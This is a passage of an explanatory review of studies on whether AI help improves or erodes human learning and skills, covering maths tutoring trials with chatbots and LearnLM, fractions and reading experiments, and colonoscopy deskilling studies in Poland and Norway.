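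AI can also help people learn from other people. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o examples of expert maths tutors' responses to pupils' mistakes and had it write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. Novices who studied these steps before writing their own responses came closer to the experts' scores than novices who studied advice from expert tutors. GPT-4o also scored the responses, though experienced tutors rated a sample as a check.

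### Tutoring trials with new problems

Tutoring trials can include the comparison groups that the Go and chess studies lack. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a trial in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics and then took an exam without help. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that had safeguards to guide them instead of giving them solutions, and the rest without AI.

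According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the comparison group during practice but 17% lower in the exam. Bastani and colleagues think these students used the chatbot as a "crutch". Students with the guided version scored 127% higher during practice and about the same in the exam, so the guided version prevented the harm but led to no detectable learning beyond what students gained from practising without it.

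A later trial found a benefit on new problems. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), researchers at Google and Eedi, a maths-teaching platform, studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform gave a prewritten hint or a live chat with a tutor, depending on the pupil's group. Each chat was randomly assigned to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching and instructed to ask questions that would lead pupils to find their own mistakes. Pupils then retried the question and later moved on to a new topic that built on the old one.

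| Share of pupils who | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on retrying | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second row matters more here, because pupils had to answer a new question by themselves. LearnLM's ten-point advantage over prewritten hints is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is less certain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points.

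An expert tutor read every message that LearnLM drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it, so the trial does not show that pupils would learn this much from a chatbot alone. The tutors approved 74.4% of the messages unchanged. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because pupils became frustrated with question after question. The trial also had no group that practised without any help, and the next topic came too soon to show whether the benefit lasted. Google and Eedi have a commercial interest in the result.

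*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 participants received maths hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Those who received ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. The tutors' hints produced a smaller gain than ChatGPT's, but the difference could be due to chance.

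### Lower scores after ten minutes of help

The clearest experimental evidence of harm comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). Its three experiments involved 1,222 people and lasted about 15 minutes each. Half the participants practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solution to every problem, so they could type "answer?" and copy the result. It was then removed without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. They could skip any problem.

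| Results on the last three problems | Practised with AI | Practised without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First fractions experiment: solved | 57% | 74% |
| First fractions experiment: skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Second fractions experiment: solved | 71% | 77% |
| Second fractions experiment: skipped | 10% | 7% |
| Reading experiment: solved | 76% | 89% |
| Reading experiment: skipped | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying. After all exclusions, the group without AI had lost 43 of 163 people and the group with AI only 6 of 191, so more of the weaker participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead used a short test that everyone took alone beforehand, and they excluded similar shares of the two groups.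 The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems in that experiment could be due to chance, so the evidence that people gave up more often comes from the other two experiments.

The gap may come from missed practice rather than from the AI making anyone worse at fractions. The comparison group worked through all the practice problems and saw the correct solution after each mistake, while many people with the AI did little of the work. Annoyance may also explain part of the gap, since people had just lost a convenient helper and had no financial reason to try hard on three more problems. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

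### Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

Doctors who already have a skill face a different risk, losing it through disuse. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. In colonoscopies without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the system was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists* gives a 95% interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. According to The Hospitalist, each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

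The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign anyone, so something other than AI use may have changed between them. Patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the study's result as a signal that needs confirmation, and an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell most at centres where it had been highest. Part of that could be chance, because a centre tends to do less well after an unusually good period.

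*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examined the same concern in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
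|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, their detection rate was still above its starting level, but the difference nearly vanished when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors had done the colonoscopies. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The experienced doctors showed no clear change at any stage, but the trial can't rule out a moderate effect. The published interval is compatible with their final rate being between about 23% and 31%, and a fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

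The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies, and may have got used to searching less thoroughly. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the problem may be a lapse of attention more than a loss of knowledge, but it would still matter to a hospital whose AI system failed for a day.

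Two other studies offer weak evidence against lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline during three years of using it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later did better than those who had learned without it. But only six doctors took part, so the two groups may have differed in talent.

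### Why some people learn and others don't

The kind of help people get clearly matters. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, two chatbots used the same underlying model, but only the ordinary one lowered exam results. What people ask for may matter too. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of people with the AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had AI (77%), and those who had ignored the AI solved 89%. People chose how to use the AI, so those who did better may have been more motivated or skilled. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but that test had only three easy problems.

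*Beyond Access* (2026) has the same weakness, because the researchers grouped students by whether and how they actually used the language model. On one statistics quiz taken without AI, undergraduates who had used the model for guidance scored 16 points higher than those who had used it without restriction, and 23 points higher than those who had not used it. Only the 23-point difference was statistically significant.

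In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that an assistant that refuses to give answers can discourage weaker learners, and that people get around the restriction if an ordinary chatbot is available. They tested an alternative on 704 people practising fractions, using an assistant that gave guidance by default but the full answer on request. Between problems, some participants saw a message about how much help they had been asking for and what this meant for their learning. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help, but only 1 point if they had asked for the whole answer.

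The messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for full answers, and raised the odds of solving a problem in the later test by about 50%. For someone who would otherwise solve 60% of the problems, that means solving about 69%. The points had no detectable effect on either. People's reliance on AI may be due more to not realising how little they are learning than to laziness. In support, Maier and colleagues note that the students in Bastani and colleagues' trial who did worse in the exam were unaware of the harm.

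That experiment tested feedback on how people used the AI. None of these trials varied outcome feedback, which is also rare in experiments on judgement. In the fractions experiments by Liu and colleagues, everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, but this did not prevent the harm. It could hardly have helped people who copied correct answers, since they had no mistakes to learn from.

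In most of the successes, people tried the task themselves before getting help. The grandmasters attempted every puzzle before they saw AlphaZero's solution, and Eedi's pupils answered a question before they met a tutor. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants wrote essays with a language model available from the start, only later, or not at all. When they had enough time, those who started with the model remembered less of the material than those who started alone. When time was short, those who started with it wrote better essays. Starting with AI can therefore make sense for someone with a deadline, even if they learn less. People who worked alone first and then got the model wrote essays about as good as those of people who never had it, so waiting avoided the poorer recall but brought no clear benefit.

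None of these studies compared using an AI during a task with using the same AI to review it afterwards. The Go players and the people who practised fractions used AI at different points, but they also differed in several other ways. Go professionals have years of training and strong reasons to improve, and they can often work out why a move is good when a program shows it to them. Someone who is unsure how to add fractions may get much less from a finished solution. A trial could separate these explanations by giving novices and experts the same program and letting half of each group use it only after they had committed to an answer.

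Expertise doesn't seem to guarantee protection against losing skill. The Polish doctors were highly experienced, and their detection rate still fell. The Norwegian trial included both experienced and less experienced doctors and found no lasting change in either group, but it was too small to detect a modest difference between them.

The evidence on longer use is not experimental either. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of records from a commercial maths platform, covering almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. The study compared problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot with problems that are harder to hand over, and supervised work with unsupervised work, so a general change among students is less likely to explain the result. By contrast, the meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning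 outcomes in higher education* found no significant relationship between how long a study lasted and the effect on learning it reported.

Harm may also shrink as people gain experience with AI. In *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026), students who had used language models for their assignments did much worse than other students in the first of three exams, but the gap was smaller in the next two. The researchers think that most students learned to use the models in ways that supported their studies. But some had used them mainly before the first exam, and may have caught up by going back to doing the work themselves.
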